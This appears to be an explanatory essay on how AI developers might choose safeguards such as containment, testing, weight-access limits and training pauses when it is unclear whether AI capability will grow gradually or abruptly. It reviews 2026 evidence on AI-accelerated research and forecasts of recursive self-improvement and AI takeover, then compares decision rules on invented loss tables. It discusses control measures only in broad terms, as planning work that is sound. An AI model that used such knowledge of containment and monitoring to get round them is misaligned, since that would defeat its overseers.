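# Choosing AI safeguards when capability growth may be gradual or abrupt

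## What is being chosen, and why does the path of capability growth matter?

AI safeguards are the measures that developers and governments use to prevent or limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They include testing, containment, monitoring, limits on who may use a system, and pauses in training. Developers have to choose most of them before anyone knows how capable the model will be. Before training a new model, for example, a company must decide which tests to run and how often, how far to cut the model off from the internet, and who may use the finished product.

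The staff who write those rules can measure the previous model's capabilities, but they can only forecast the next one's. Suppose the previous model could complete programming tasks that take a person a day. The old rules will probably still work if its successor can complete two-day tasks. But if the successor can complete six-week projects, the old tests may be too easy to show how much it has improved, and engineers will have designed the containment for a weaker system.

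Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced a version of this problem in 2026. It had set an early warning threshold for the risk that AI systems would speed up AI research itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the same models had already crossed the threshold. Although Anthropic had written its rule in advance, there was still room to argue about whether a real model had crossed the threshold.

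### Safeguards and the paths they fit

Capability means what an AI system can do, and a path is how capabilities change over time. On a gradual path, each new system is only a little more capable than the last, so lessons from one carry over to the next. On an abrupt path, capabilities rise so much between two checks that safeguards fitted to the earlier system may fail on the later one. Whether a path is abrupt therefore depends partly on how often the developer checks.

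A tailored safeguard is one that its designers expect to work best on one path of capability growth. A developer who expects gradual growth might re-run the previous model's tests on each new model and add a few harder items. This takes little work, keeps results comparable between models, and catches most of what changes while growth stays gradual. After a leap, it is almost useless because nobody has written tests for the new abilities. A developer who expects a leap could instead pause training at short intervals and examine the model from scratch each time, but on a gradual path this would take a lot of work and find little.

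A robust safeguard works acceptably on every path under consideration, though on each path another safeguard may work better. One candidate is a tight limit on the number of people who can access a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, lists such a limit as a goal of the company's security work. A thief who copies the weights does damage whether the model is slightly or vastly better than the one before, so the case for the limit doesn't depend on a forecast of capability growth.

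An adaptive safeguard starts in one form and changes when an agreed warning sign appears. For example, a developer might release a model to everyone under routine monitoring, but commit to restricting it to vetted users if it scores above a set threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. This is usually less burdensome than restricting the model permanently, but it works only if the warning sign appears and someone acts on it before the harm occurs.

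### Smooth in inputs, sudden in time

Whether growth counts as gradual also depends on what one measures it against. AI capabilities grow because developers add computation, research effort and data. Capability can rise fairly regularly with those inputs and still rise sharply over time if the inputs start to grow faster.

Suppose that, on an invented scale, every doubling of total input adds one point of capability. Capability plotted against the number of doublings is then a straight line with no jumps. If inputs double every *T* months and the developer checks its models every *c* months, capability rises by *c*/*T* points between checks.

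| Inputs double every | Points gained between half-yearly checks | Checks a year that keep each step to one point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 6 | 12 |

Capability depends on input in the same way in every row. But a developer in the last row who still tests twice a year will find each model six points above the previous one, so growth is abrupt for that developer.

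Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI systems will automate scientific research and development, producing more numerous and more efficient AI systems that automate still more research. This loop could shrink the doubling time, leaving very little calendar time to notice a problem and react. Google DeepMind's strategy therefore assumes nothing about the pace of progress in months or years. It does assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capability makes no large jumps while inputs rise gradually.

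Some safeguards depend on the inputs to training, such as a rule that requires a new round of tests after every set increase in computation. Such a rule remains useful at any pace of growth, as long as computation is a fair guide to capability. Other safeguards depend on the calendar, including nearly everything that people have to do at human speed, such as hiring reviewers, repairing software in power stations or passing a law. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. During a review of that length, models would gain about 0.4 of a point in the first row of the table. In the last row, they would gain about two and a half points, and the reviewers would be approving a system that the developer had long since surpassed.

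The relation between input and capability could also break. A new training method or a further increase in scale might produce a large jump in capability in a single step. More frequent checks protect much less against such a jump than against growth that is fast but continuous, because the last check before the jump looks normal and the next one comes after it.

The size of each step in capability, the speed of growth, and the date at which advanced AI arrives are separate. Advanced AI could arrive in 2027 after dozens of small steps within a year, or in 2050 in one leap after two decades of little progress. An early date leaves less time to prepare any safeguard, but it does not determine which safeguard to prepare.

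Recent data from Anthropic show how hard it can be to tell a one-off jump in capability from a lasting change in the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the company's public models alone allow a reassuring reading, in which capability jumped once at Claude Mythos, a model of early 2026, and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. He argued that this reading fails once the chart includes the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, and that the rate itself seems to have risen. After a one-off jump, a developer can refit its safeguards once and return to its old schedule, but a lasting change in the rate means checking more often from then on. Until METR published its study, people outside the company did not have the data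 to choose between the two readings.

### What forecasters disagreed about in 2026

That study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the newest substantial evidence on the path of capability growth. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on an index of many benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is the study's central figure, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It tentatively guessed that help from AI systems accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

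The table shows roughly this situation. By METR's estimate, a developer that tests every six months would now see capability gains between tests 1.9 times as large as before, even though computation was not growing any faster. The increase came from research effort, much of which AI now supplies.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. A developer that tests every six months would hardly need to change its schedule at 1.1, but at 2.9 it would have to test almost three times as often to keep the capability gain between tests the same size. The benchmark tasks also tend to have clear right answers, which much real research does not.

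Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a recipe. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the work. Some acceleration seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

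Forecasters who start from this kind of evidence reach dates decades apart. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes detailed forecasts, is at the early end. In spring 2026 it was forecasting the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), brought the dates only slightly closer. It also made explicit that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition that had earlier been left vague.

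Within a week of METR's publication, the group revised its dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They say they published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors. Their simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

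*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026, gives a much later date. The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) under a strict definition. The system must be on sale, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 2047. Someone who accepted both expert medians would put the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

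Definitions explain only part of the gap between 2028 and 2050. An automated coder has to replace the software engineers at one AI company, while the panel's AGI has to beat strong professionals in law, accountancy, the desk work of medicine and everything else, at a bounded price. Yet Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is, if anything, a higher bar than the panel's, apart from the limit on cost. The panel's medians imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

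Neither group has earned much deference on near-term questions, because both have underestimated progress. The panel's median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR reported a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The panel's figures may also be out of date, because it answered months before METR's study of Anthropic. The AI Futures forecasters now infer a speed-up from METR's work that had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive of their August models. Both records are reasons to lean towards earlier dates, but weaker reasons to settle on a particular year.

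Forecasts of AGI have also shifted over longer periods. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected examples in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and RAND researchers checked. In one large survey series, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. When the 2023 survey asked about "full automation of labor", the median was 2116, so a change in wording moved the answer by 69 years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for its own, easier definition of AGI fell from about 2070 to about 2033 in some six years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none looked especially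 reliable.

Most of these figures are dates, but a developer choosing safeguards also needs to know how large the steps in capability will be and how quickly they will come. Expert sources are even vaguer about that. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treated a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible up to 2030. Sarma and colleagues list the speed of capability gain as a separate dispute from whether present methods can reach AGI. They also note that extrapolating a trend line assumes continuity, so it cannot predict an abrupt break.

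The dispute over how quickly AI capability will grow predates current AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued from the 2000s onwards that an AI able to improve its own design might go from modest to overwhelming ability in very little time. One of his analogies was human evolution, in which fairly small changes to the brain separated people from other apes and had enormous consequences. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, replied in 2018 that before anyone builds a system that transforms the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and competitors will already have put it to work. As a test of his view, he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The two debated at length in 2021 without reaching agreement.

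The continuous growth Christiano describes has always been fast. In November 2026 lectures, he predicted much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research, and saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. These predictions are compatible with continuous growth because they don't require capability to leap out of proportion to its inputs. His alarm is far from a consensus. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that many premises of such arguments remain hotly contested, and that even among people who fear extreme risks, most think those risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

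### Deep uncertainty

Planners call this condition deep uncertainty, meaning that the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the possible futures or the models that link actions to results. An insurer who covers ten thousand houses against fire cannot tell which will burn, but has good data on how often houses burn and a sound idea of how much smoke alarms help. An AI developer has no comparable knowledge of the danger it faces or of how well its safeguards work. Christiano, who believes the danger is grave, said that no quantitative model or reference class can be used to estimate it, and that any number expresses somebody's subjective opinion. More data might not bring agreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

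The usual way to choose under ordinary uncertainty is to multiply the loss on each path by that path's probability, add up the results, and take the option with the smallest total. Here the result depends on probabilities that are disputed. A developer who believes Lifland and colleagues and one who believes the median panellist could do the same calculation for the same safeguards and reach opposite plans. Averaging the dates does not help, because a programme built around the late 2030s, the midpoint between 2027 and 2050, would be far too late if the earlier date is right and about a decade early if the later one is.

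Ignoring unlikely paths is also risky. In August 2026, one path had less than a 5% chance under the AI Futures models, but three months later the AI Futures forecasters thought the world was on it. A planner who had ruled out every path below 5% would have ruled out that one.

The developer also can't wait until the path is clear. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which research and preparation for severe harms have to begin before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. If a safeguard takes a year to build, the developer has to choose it by guessing what next year's models will be like. But a plan that assumes imminent danger can also fail if it uses up its money, staff and supporters' patience preparing for 2027 and the year turns out to be uneventful. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, put the probability of a superhuman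 AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under one half. He called a plan bad if it assumes there will be more time than that, and equally bad if it assumes the crucial events will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners treat forecasts the way defence staffs treat contingencies. Defence staffs prepare for plausible, terrible attacks without waiting for consensus on their probability. For AI, the RAND researchers suggest concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. The developer must still decide which safeguards to have in place before any trigger occurs. Heavy restrictions on a model that proves only slightly better than the last waste money and hold back useful work, while light restrictions on a far more capable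 model may fail when they are needed most. Without agreed probabilities to weigh one error against the other, the developer needs a decision rule that requires less information.

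## When does one safeguard for every path beat a safeguard built for one?

Several decision rules work without agreed probabilities, and an invented example shows where they agree and differ. A developer is about to train a new model and must choose one of three safeguards for the coming year. Two are the tailored safeguards already described. The one for gradual growth re-runs old tests with harder items added, and the one for abrupt growth pauses training frequently. The third is the robust safeguard, a package of strict containment and broad testing that stays the same whatever the model scores.

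The table gives the loss, in points, from each safeguard on each path. The numbers are made up. Each loss is the cost of running the safeguard plus the harm it fails to prevent, and a loss of 20 is twice as bad as a loss of 10.

| Safeguard | Loss if growth is gradual | Loss if growth is abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to gradual growth | 10 | 100 |
| Tailored to abrupt growth | 50 | 30 |
| Robust | 20 | 45 |

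The robust safeguard is second best on both paths, so a developer has reason to choose it only when unsure which path is coming.

Decision theorists call such a grid a state-consequence matrix. Helgeson (2018) points out in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that drawing one up assumes the decision maker has already thought of every action worth considering and every contingency that matters. Some theories also require that the choice of action does not affect which state occurs. AI safeguards can break this requirement, because a long pause in training slows growth, and checking twice as often turns some abrupt paths into gradual ones. The example avoids the problem by stipulating that growth is abrupt if capability rises by more than a set amount in six months, whichever safeguard the developer uses, and that none of the three safeguards affects how fast capability rises.

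### Choosing with a probability

Let *p* be the probability of abrupt growth, so that gradual growth has probability 1 − *p*. The probability-weighted total for each safeguard, its expected loss, is then:

- Tailored to gradual growth: 10(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 10 + 90*p*
- Tailored to abrupt growth: 50(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 50 − 20*p*
- Robust: 20(1 − *p*) + 45*p* = 20 + 25*p*

The robust safeguard has a lower expected loss than the gradual-growth one when 20 + 25*p* is less than 10 + 90*p*, which means *p* must be above about 15%. It has a lower expected loss than the abrupt-growth one when 20 + 25*p* is less than 50 − 20*p*, which means *p* must be below about 67%. Between those two figures, it has the lowest expected loss of the three.

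| Probability of abrupt growth | Tailored to gradual | Tailored to abrupt | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | 49 | 21.3 |
| 20% | 28 | 46 | 25 |
| 40% | 46 | 42 | 30 |
| 60% | 64 | 38 | 35 |
| 80% | 82 | 34 | 40 |

The range from 15% to 67% is wide enough that someone who puts abrupt growth at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% should choose the same safeguard. The developer only needs enough evidence to place the probability within that range, not an exact figure. Even that evidence may be hard to get from forecasts that mostly give dates.

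The comparison with the gradual-growth safeguard follows a general condition. The robust safeguard has the lower expected loss when

*p* × (loss it avoids on the abrupt path) > (1 − *p*) × (its extra cost on the gradual path).

In the example, compared with the gradual-growth safeguard, the robust safeguard avoids 100 − 45 = 55 points if growth is abrupt and adds 20 − 10 = 10 points if growth is gradual, so it is better when 55*p* > 10(1 − *p*). Compared with the abrupt-growth safeguard, it avoids 30 points if growth is gradual and adds 15 if growth is abrupt, so it is better when 30(1 − *p*) > 15*p*.

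Both conditions must hold at once, and the range of *p* where they do can be very narrow. Suppose strict containment were more of a burden, and the robust safeguard lost 40 points on the gradual path instead of 20. It would then be the best choice only for *p* between about 35% and 40%. A robust safeguard is attractive when it is hardly more of a burden than the gradual-growth option if growth is gradual, and protects nearly as well as the abrupt-growth option if growth is abrupt. If it falls well short on either count, the developer is usually better off preparing for one path.

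### Choosing without one

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, the oldest of the rules that do without *p*. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), a history of decision theory, Wald argued in 1939 that a statistician who declines to assign probabilities to the possible states of the world can reasonably choose the procedure with the smallest maximum risk. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) presents the choice as a game in which Nature picks the state and the statistician picks the procedure without seeing Nature's move. Wald conceded that Nature hardly wants to harm the statistician, but since nobody knows Nature's choice, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature did want to.

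The largest loss is 100 for the gradual-growth safeguard, 50 for the abrupt-growth one and 45 for the robust one, so the robust safeguard is the minimax choice for losses.

Minimax regret applies the same idea to regret, the extra loss from a choice compared with the best choice for the path that occurs. The usual reference for the rule is Leonard Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), an article on Wald's work. The lowest possible loss is 10 on the gradual path and 30 on the abrupt path. Subtracting each figure from its column of the loss table gives the regrets.

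| Safeguard | Regret if gradual | Regret if abrupt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to gradual growth | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Tailored to abrupt growth | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Robust | 10 | 15 | 15 |

The robust safeguard does better again, by a much larger margin. Savage later moved away from rules of this kind. His book *The Foundations of Statistics*, published three years later, set out the theory that Giocoli describes as economists' standard of rational choice. In this theory, a rational person assigns probabilities to everything uncertain, updates them as evidence arrives and maximises expected utility.

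Robust satisficing has a different origin. The economist Herbert Simon objected to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his circumstances clearly and in detail and can compute the best course open to him. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) questions whether real firms contain anyone like that. He proposed satisficing instead, which means settling for an option that is good enough. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing"*, traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, combined satisficing with robustness. In their approach, the decision maker first asks what outcome is good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

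Suppose the developer accepts any loss up to 45. The gradual-growth safeguard meets that limit only if growth is gradual, the abrupt-growth safeguard only if growth is abrupt, and the robust safeguard on both paths. All three rules therefore lead to the robust safeguard. But with only two paths to count, robust satisficing singles it out only for limits from 45 to just under 50. At 44, each safeguard meets the limit on exactly one path, so the rule cannot separate them. At 50, the abrupt-growth safeguard also meets the limit on both paths.

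### Where the rules part

Small changes to the table can make the two rules disagree. If the robust safeguard loses 55 points on the abrupt path instead of 45, its largest loss exceeds the abrupt-growth safeguard's 50, so a developer using minimax loss switches to the abrupt-growth safeguard. A developer using minimax regret stays with the robust safeguard, because its largest regret is 25, compared with 40 for the abrupt-growth safeguard.

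Minimax loss gives questionable advice here. It compares only the robust safeguard's loss on the abrupt path with the other safeguard's loss on the gradual path. Switching from the robust safeguard to the other reduces the developer's loss by 25 points if growth is abrupt and increases it by 30 points if growth is gradual. The switch is worthwhile only if the probability of abrupt growth is above about 55%, and the developer adopted minimax loss because it had no estimate of that probability.

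Minimax regret has its own weakness, because adding an irrelevant option can change the result. Suppose the original table had a fourth safeguard, under which the developer keeps every new model in a sealed laboratory. It loses 120 points on the gradual path, because nobody gets any use from the models, and nothing on the abrupt path. The best possible loss on the abrupt path therefore falls from 30 to 0, which raises the robust safeguard's largest regret from 15 to 45, while the abrupt-growth safeguard's stays at 40. A developer using minimax regret would now choose the abrupt-growth safeguard over the robust one, even though neither has changed and the sealed laboratory itself ranks last, with a largest regret of 110.

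In a third variation, both minimax rules choose a safeguard that never has the lowest expected loss. Suppose the robust safeguard loses 45 points on either path. Its largest loss is 45 and its largest regret is 35, both still the lowest of the original three. But its expected loss is 45 whatever *p* is. The gradual-growth safeguard has a lower expected loss whenever *p* is under about 39%, and the abrupt-growth safeguard does whenever *p* is over 25%. Together, those ranges cover every value of *p*, so one of the tailored safeguards always does better.

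The developer could get a lower expected loss than the 45-point safeguard on both paths by drawing lots, with a 20% chance of adopting the gradual-growth safeguard and an 80% chance of adopting the abrupt-growth one. A lottery's expected loss is the weighted average of its options' losses, as lecture notes from Simon Fraser University illustrate with a case where a lottery is the minimax choice. Here the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 42 on the gradual path and 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44 on the abrupt path. Wald called a procedure admissible if no other procedure does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, so the 45-point safeguard is inadmissible once lotteries are allowed.

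Few boards would choose containment for a frontier model by lot. If one did and growth turned out to be abrupt, it would have a one-in-five chance of holding the safeguard that loses 100, so a developer that cares about the worst result that could actually happen may reject the lottery. Still, comparing a robust safeguard with a lottery is a useful check on whether it gives up too much to protect against both paths. In the original table, no lottery between the tailored safeguards does as well as the robust one on both paths. Matching its loss of 20 on the gradual path would take a 75% chance of the gradual-growth safeguard, which raises the expected loss on the abrupt path to 82.5. That robust safeguard is worth having for some values of *p*, but one that loses 45 on each path gives up too much to make the losses equal. Splitting a budget between the two tailored safeguards is a separate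 question, because a half-built containment system may not work at all.

### How good is "good enough"?

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) is the fullest philosophical assessment of robust satisficing, the rule of préferring plans that perform reasonably well across many possible futures to plans that are optimal for one. Mogensen and Thorstad examine the rule as a companion to Robust Decision Making, a method from RAND that runs candidate plans through many simulated futures, and whose developers usually recommend choosing this way. They find the rule more defensible than its neglect by philosophers would suggest, but only in a form that differs from the one planners generally use.

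Mogensen and Thorstad consider decision makers whose evidence narrows a probability only to a range. Suppose the developer in the example can say only that *p* lies between 5% and 75%. One rule in the philosophical literature permits any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. All three safeguards qualify, so the rule doesn't help the developer choose. A stricter rule permits only an option that is best for every probability in the range, and none qualifies. Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules give a single probability too much influence. They object similarly to choosing the option whose worst expected loss over the range is smallest, because only the extreme probabilities affect the result. In this example, that rule favours the robust safeguard, whose worst expected loss is 38.8 points, against 49 and 77.5 for the other two.

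Robust satisficing considers the whole range of admissible probabilities. In the version that Mogensen and Thorstad concentrate on, the decision maker measures the share of them for which an option's expected loss is acceptable. They contrast this with the "domain criterion" that Martin Starr proposed in 1966, which measures the share for which an option is best. The results below assume that the developer treats every *p* from 0% to 100% as admissible and equally weighted.

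| Safeguard | Share of probabilities for which it is best | Share for which its expected loss is 45 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to gradual growth | 15% | 39% |
| Tailored to abrupt growth | 33% | 75% |
| Robust | 51% | 100% |

Both measures favour the robust safeguard. This version is also much less sensitive to the limit than counting paths was. The robust safeguard ranks first, with no ties, for any limit between about 24 and 50.

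Mogensen and Thorstad prefer the "good enough" measure to the "best" measure for a reason drawn from voting theory. They treat each admissible probability as a voter. Under Starr's criterion, each voter backs one favourite, so similar candidates can split the vote. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the combined policy comes in two versions and its supporters divide evenly, the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Under approval voting, each voter backs every acceptable candidate, so similar candidates don't split the vote.

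The same thing can happen to a safeguard. Suppose an engineer proposes a slight variant of the robust package that loses 20.4 points on the gradual path and 44.4 on the abrupt one. The original is now best for about 25% of probabilities and the variant for 27%, so the abrupt-growth safeguard wins with 33%. With a limit of 45, the original and the variant are both acceptable for every probability, while the abrupt-growth safeguard is still acceptable for only 75%. Any safeguard can have many variants, so a rule is a poor guide if its result depends on how finely someone divides the options.

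This argument only works if the limit stays fixed when the list of options changes. Robust Decision Making usually sets the limit on regret, which depends on what else is available, as the sealed laboratory showed. With a regret limit of 40, the robust and abrupt-growth safeguards in the original table both pass on both paths. After the sealed laboratory is added, only the abrupt-growth safeguard does. RAND's researchers defend regret by arguing that today's decision makers want choices that won't look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad understand this wish but give it less weight, and they recommend a fixed limit on the loss itself.

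Mogensen and Thorstad also distinguish robust satisficing from two other rules called satisficing. Simon's satisficer saves effort by looking through options only until one is good enough. That doesn't justify the rule for a developer who already has three proposals to compare. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that a person may knowingly choose a good-enough option even when a better one would require no further sacrifice. If robust satisficing allowed this, it would have absurd results. Mogensen and Thorstad's 2020 working paper, also titled *Tough enough?*, gives the example of a climate policy that keeps emissions and expenses within acceptable limits, when another policy would reduce both further in every plausible future. In the safeguard example, a botched version of the robust package that lost 40 points on the gradual path and 45 on the abrupt one would still pass. The remedy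 is to require options to stay within the limit, then discard any that another option beats on every path.

Its proponents say the weakest part of the case is the choice of approval voting. It avoids vote-splitting, but voting methods that don't require a line between acceptable and unacceptable might do better. These planning methods also have little track record, because planners have used them on problems whose results will take decades to appear. The known failures of conventional forecasting don't show that this replacement works.

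### Should the developer form probabilities anyway?

Defenders of expected utility think this machinery is unnecessary. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not settle the probabilities of every outcome, but his advice to policymakers is still to use expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". For AI safeguards, that would mean making an honest guess at *p* and choosing the safeguard with the lowest expected loss.

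The standard reply is that the choice that is best under the developer's guess may be terrible under other probabilities that the evidence also allows. If the developer guesses a 10% chance of abrupt growth, the gradual-growth safeguard has an expected loss of 19, against 22.5 for the robust one, so following the guess reduces expected loss by 3.5 points. If 40% would have been the better figure, the expected losses are 46 and 30, and following the guess increases expected loss by 16 points.

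Broome's side replies that a developer who finds 10% and 40% equally credible should use the average, 25%, instead of 10%. At 25% the robust safeguard is best, with an expected loss of 26.3 against 32.5 and 45. With this averaging, expected loss already accounts for doubt about the guess. In the original table, the two camps mostly recommend the same safeguard for different reasons. They disagree when the considered guess is below 15% or above 67%, or when the robust safeguard is so expensive that no guess supports it.

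A theorem of Wald's strengthens the case for using probabilities. Some procedures are the best choice under some assignment of probabilities to the states, or are the limit of a series of such choices. Wald proved that, under very general conditions, any other procedure can be replaced by one of these that does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The 45-point safeguard can be replaced in this way, since it isn't the best choice for any value of *p* and a lottery beats it. So even a developer who refuses to name a probability should avoid choices that no probability could justify.

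Wald also showed that, under general conditions, the minimax procedure is the best choice for the least favourable probabilities, which are those that make the lowest achievable expected loss as high as possible. In the original table, that loss peaks at about 36.7, when *p* is two-thirds. A developer that applies minimax loss strictly and can choose at random would pick the robust safeguard with probability four-ninths and the abrupt-growth safeguard with probability five-ninths. Its expected loss would then be about 36.7 on either path. In effect, the developer plans as if abrupt growth were twice as likely as gradual growth, without any evidence for that.

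This argument does not require the developer to believe any particular probability. Giocoli records that Wald rejected the view that every uncertainty calls for a probability, and used hypothetical probabilities as a tool for proving theorems. The theorem rules out some bad choices but does not pick among the rest, and in the original table, choosing the robust safeguard is consistent with any *p* from 15% to 67%. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso go further, arguing that trying to maximise utility may be self-deceptive where probabilities cannot be meaningfully specified. On their view, an expected loss of 26.3 based on an invented probability of 25% is more precise than the developer's knowledge supports.

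The strongest objection to robust satisficing is that it also relies on probabilities. To say that an option is acceptable for 75% of the admissible probabilities, someone has to decide how much weight to give each one. If those weights express how likely each probability is to be correct, they can be used to average the probabilities. Equal weights over every *p* from 0% to 100% give an average of 50%, so a developer who claimed to have no probability for abrupt growth does have one. Savage made the general form of this argument.

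Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a way to avoid this problem. When the evidence is vague, the right state of mind may itself be vague, and the full range of admissible probabilities represents it. The probabilities need not be rival candidates for a single right answer. The weights then measure how much of the range supports an option, and do not stand for probabilities themselves. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. They note that planners often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that one of them is correct but nobody has found it.

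The reply is even weaker when the developer counts paths instead of using probabilities. Exactly one path will occur, so giving each path equal weight looks much like giving it equal probability. In the two-path example, choosing the safeguard that meets the limit on more paths is the same as maximising the chance of meeting it when *p* is 50%. But the robust safeguard stays within 45 points on both paths, so it meets the limit whatever the weights. Weights matter only when every safeguard fails on at least one path, and then the developer is better off stating them openly than leaving them implicit in a count.

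*Robust Satisficing* (Long, 2023) presents a more recent formal version that starts instead from probabilities in data. The goal is to find the solution that best attains an acceptable target even when the true probabilities differ from those in the data. This suits a warehouse with years of sales records, but an AI developer has no comparable record of abrupt growth to start from.

### When a loss cannot be undone

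The example has so far treated 100 points as a bad year, but some losses from AI would be permanent. A developer can relax overly cautious safeguards the next year, but it cannot undo the theft of its model weights, and nobody could recover from a catastrophe that killed most people.

The obvious way to include such a loss is to raise the figure of 100. If the gradual-growth safeguard lost 1,000 points on the abrupt path and nothing else changed, the robust safeguard would beat it whenever *p* exceeded about 1%, compared with 15% before. At 10,000 points, the threshold would be about 0.1%. A developer who was almost certain that growth would be gradual could then still have good reason to choose the robust safeguard.

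But something else would probably change too, because the robust safeguard might also fail. Suppose that, if growth is abrupt, the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 10% with the gradual-growth safeguard, 3% with the robust one and 1% with the abrupt-growth one. We can count the catastrophe as a loss of 10,000 points and add its expected loss to the original losses.

| Safeguard | Loss if growth is gradual | Chance of catastrophe if growth is abrupt | Total loss if growth is abrupt |
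|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to gradual growth | 10 | 10% | 1,100 |
| Tailored to abrupt growth | 50 | 1% | 130 |
| Robust | 20 | 3% | 345 |

The robust safeguard is now best only for *p* between about 1.3% and 12%. Above that, the developer should prepare for abrupt growth, which is also the choice under both minimax rules. If the robust safeguard could also reduce the chance of catastrophe to 1%, it would be best from about 1% to 67%. Irreversible loss is therefore a strong reason to avoid the safeguard that works only on the gradual path. Whether it favors the robust safeguard depends on how well that safeguard prevents the irreversible part of the harm, since a compromise that is acceptable for ordinary losses may be far too weak for permanent ones.

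Regret is a particularly poor measure of such losses. If every available safeguard led to the same catastrophe on the abrupt path, all of them would have zero regret on that path, and minimax regret would choose whichever worked best if growth stayed gradual. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate this with a runaway greenhouse effect that leaves the planet unfit for life. People would still call it a catastrophe if they learned that nothing could have prevented it. Mogensen and Thorstad give this as another reason for a fixed limit. A developer with such a limit would see that none of its safeguards is good enough and that it needs another option, perhaps not training the model.

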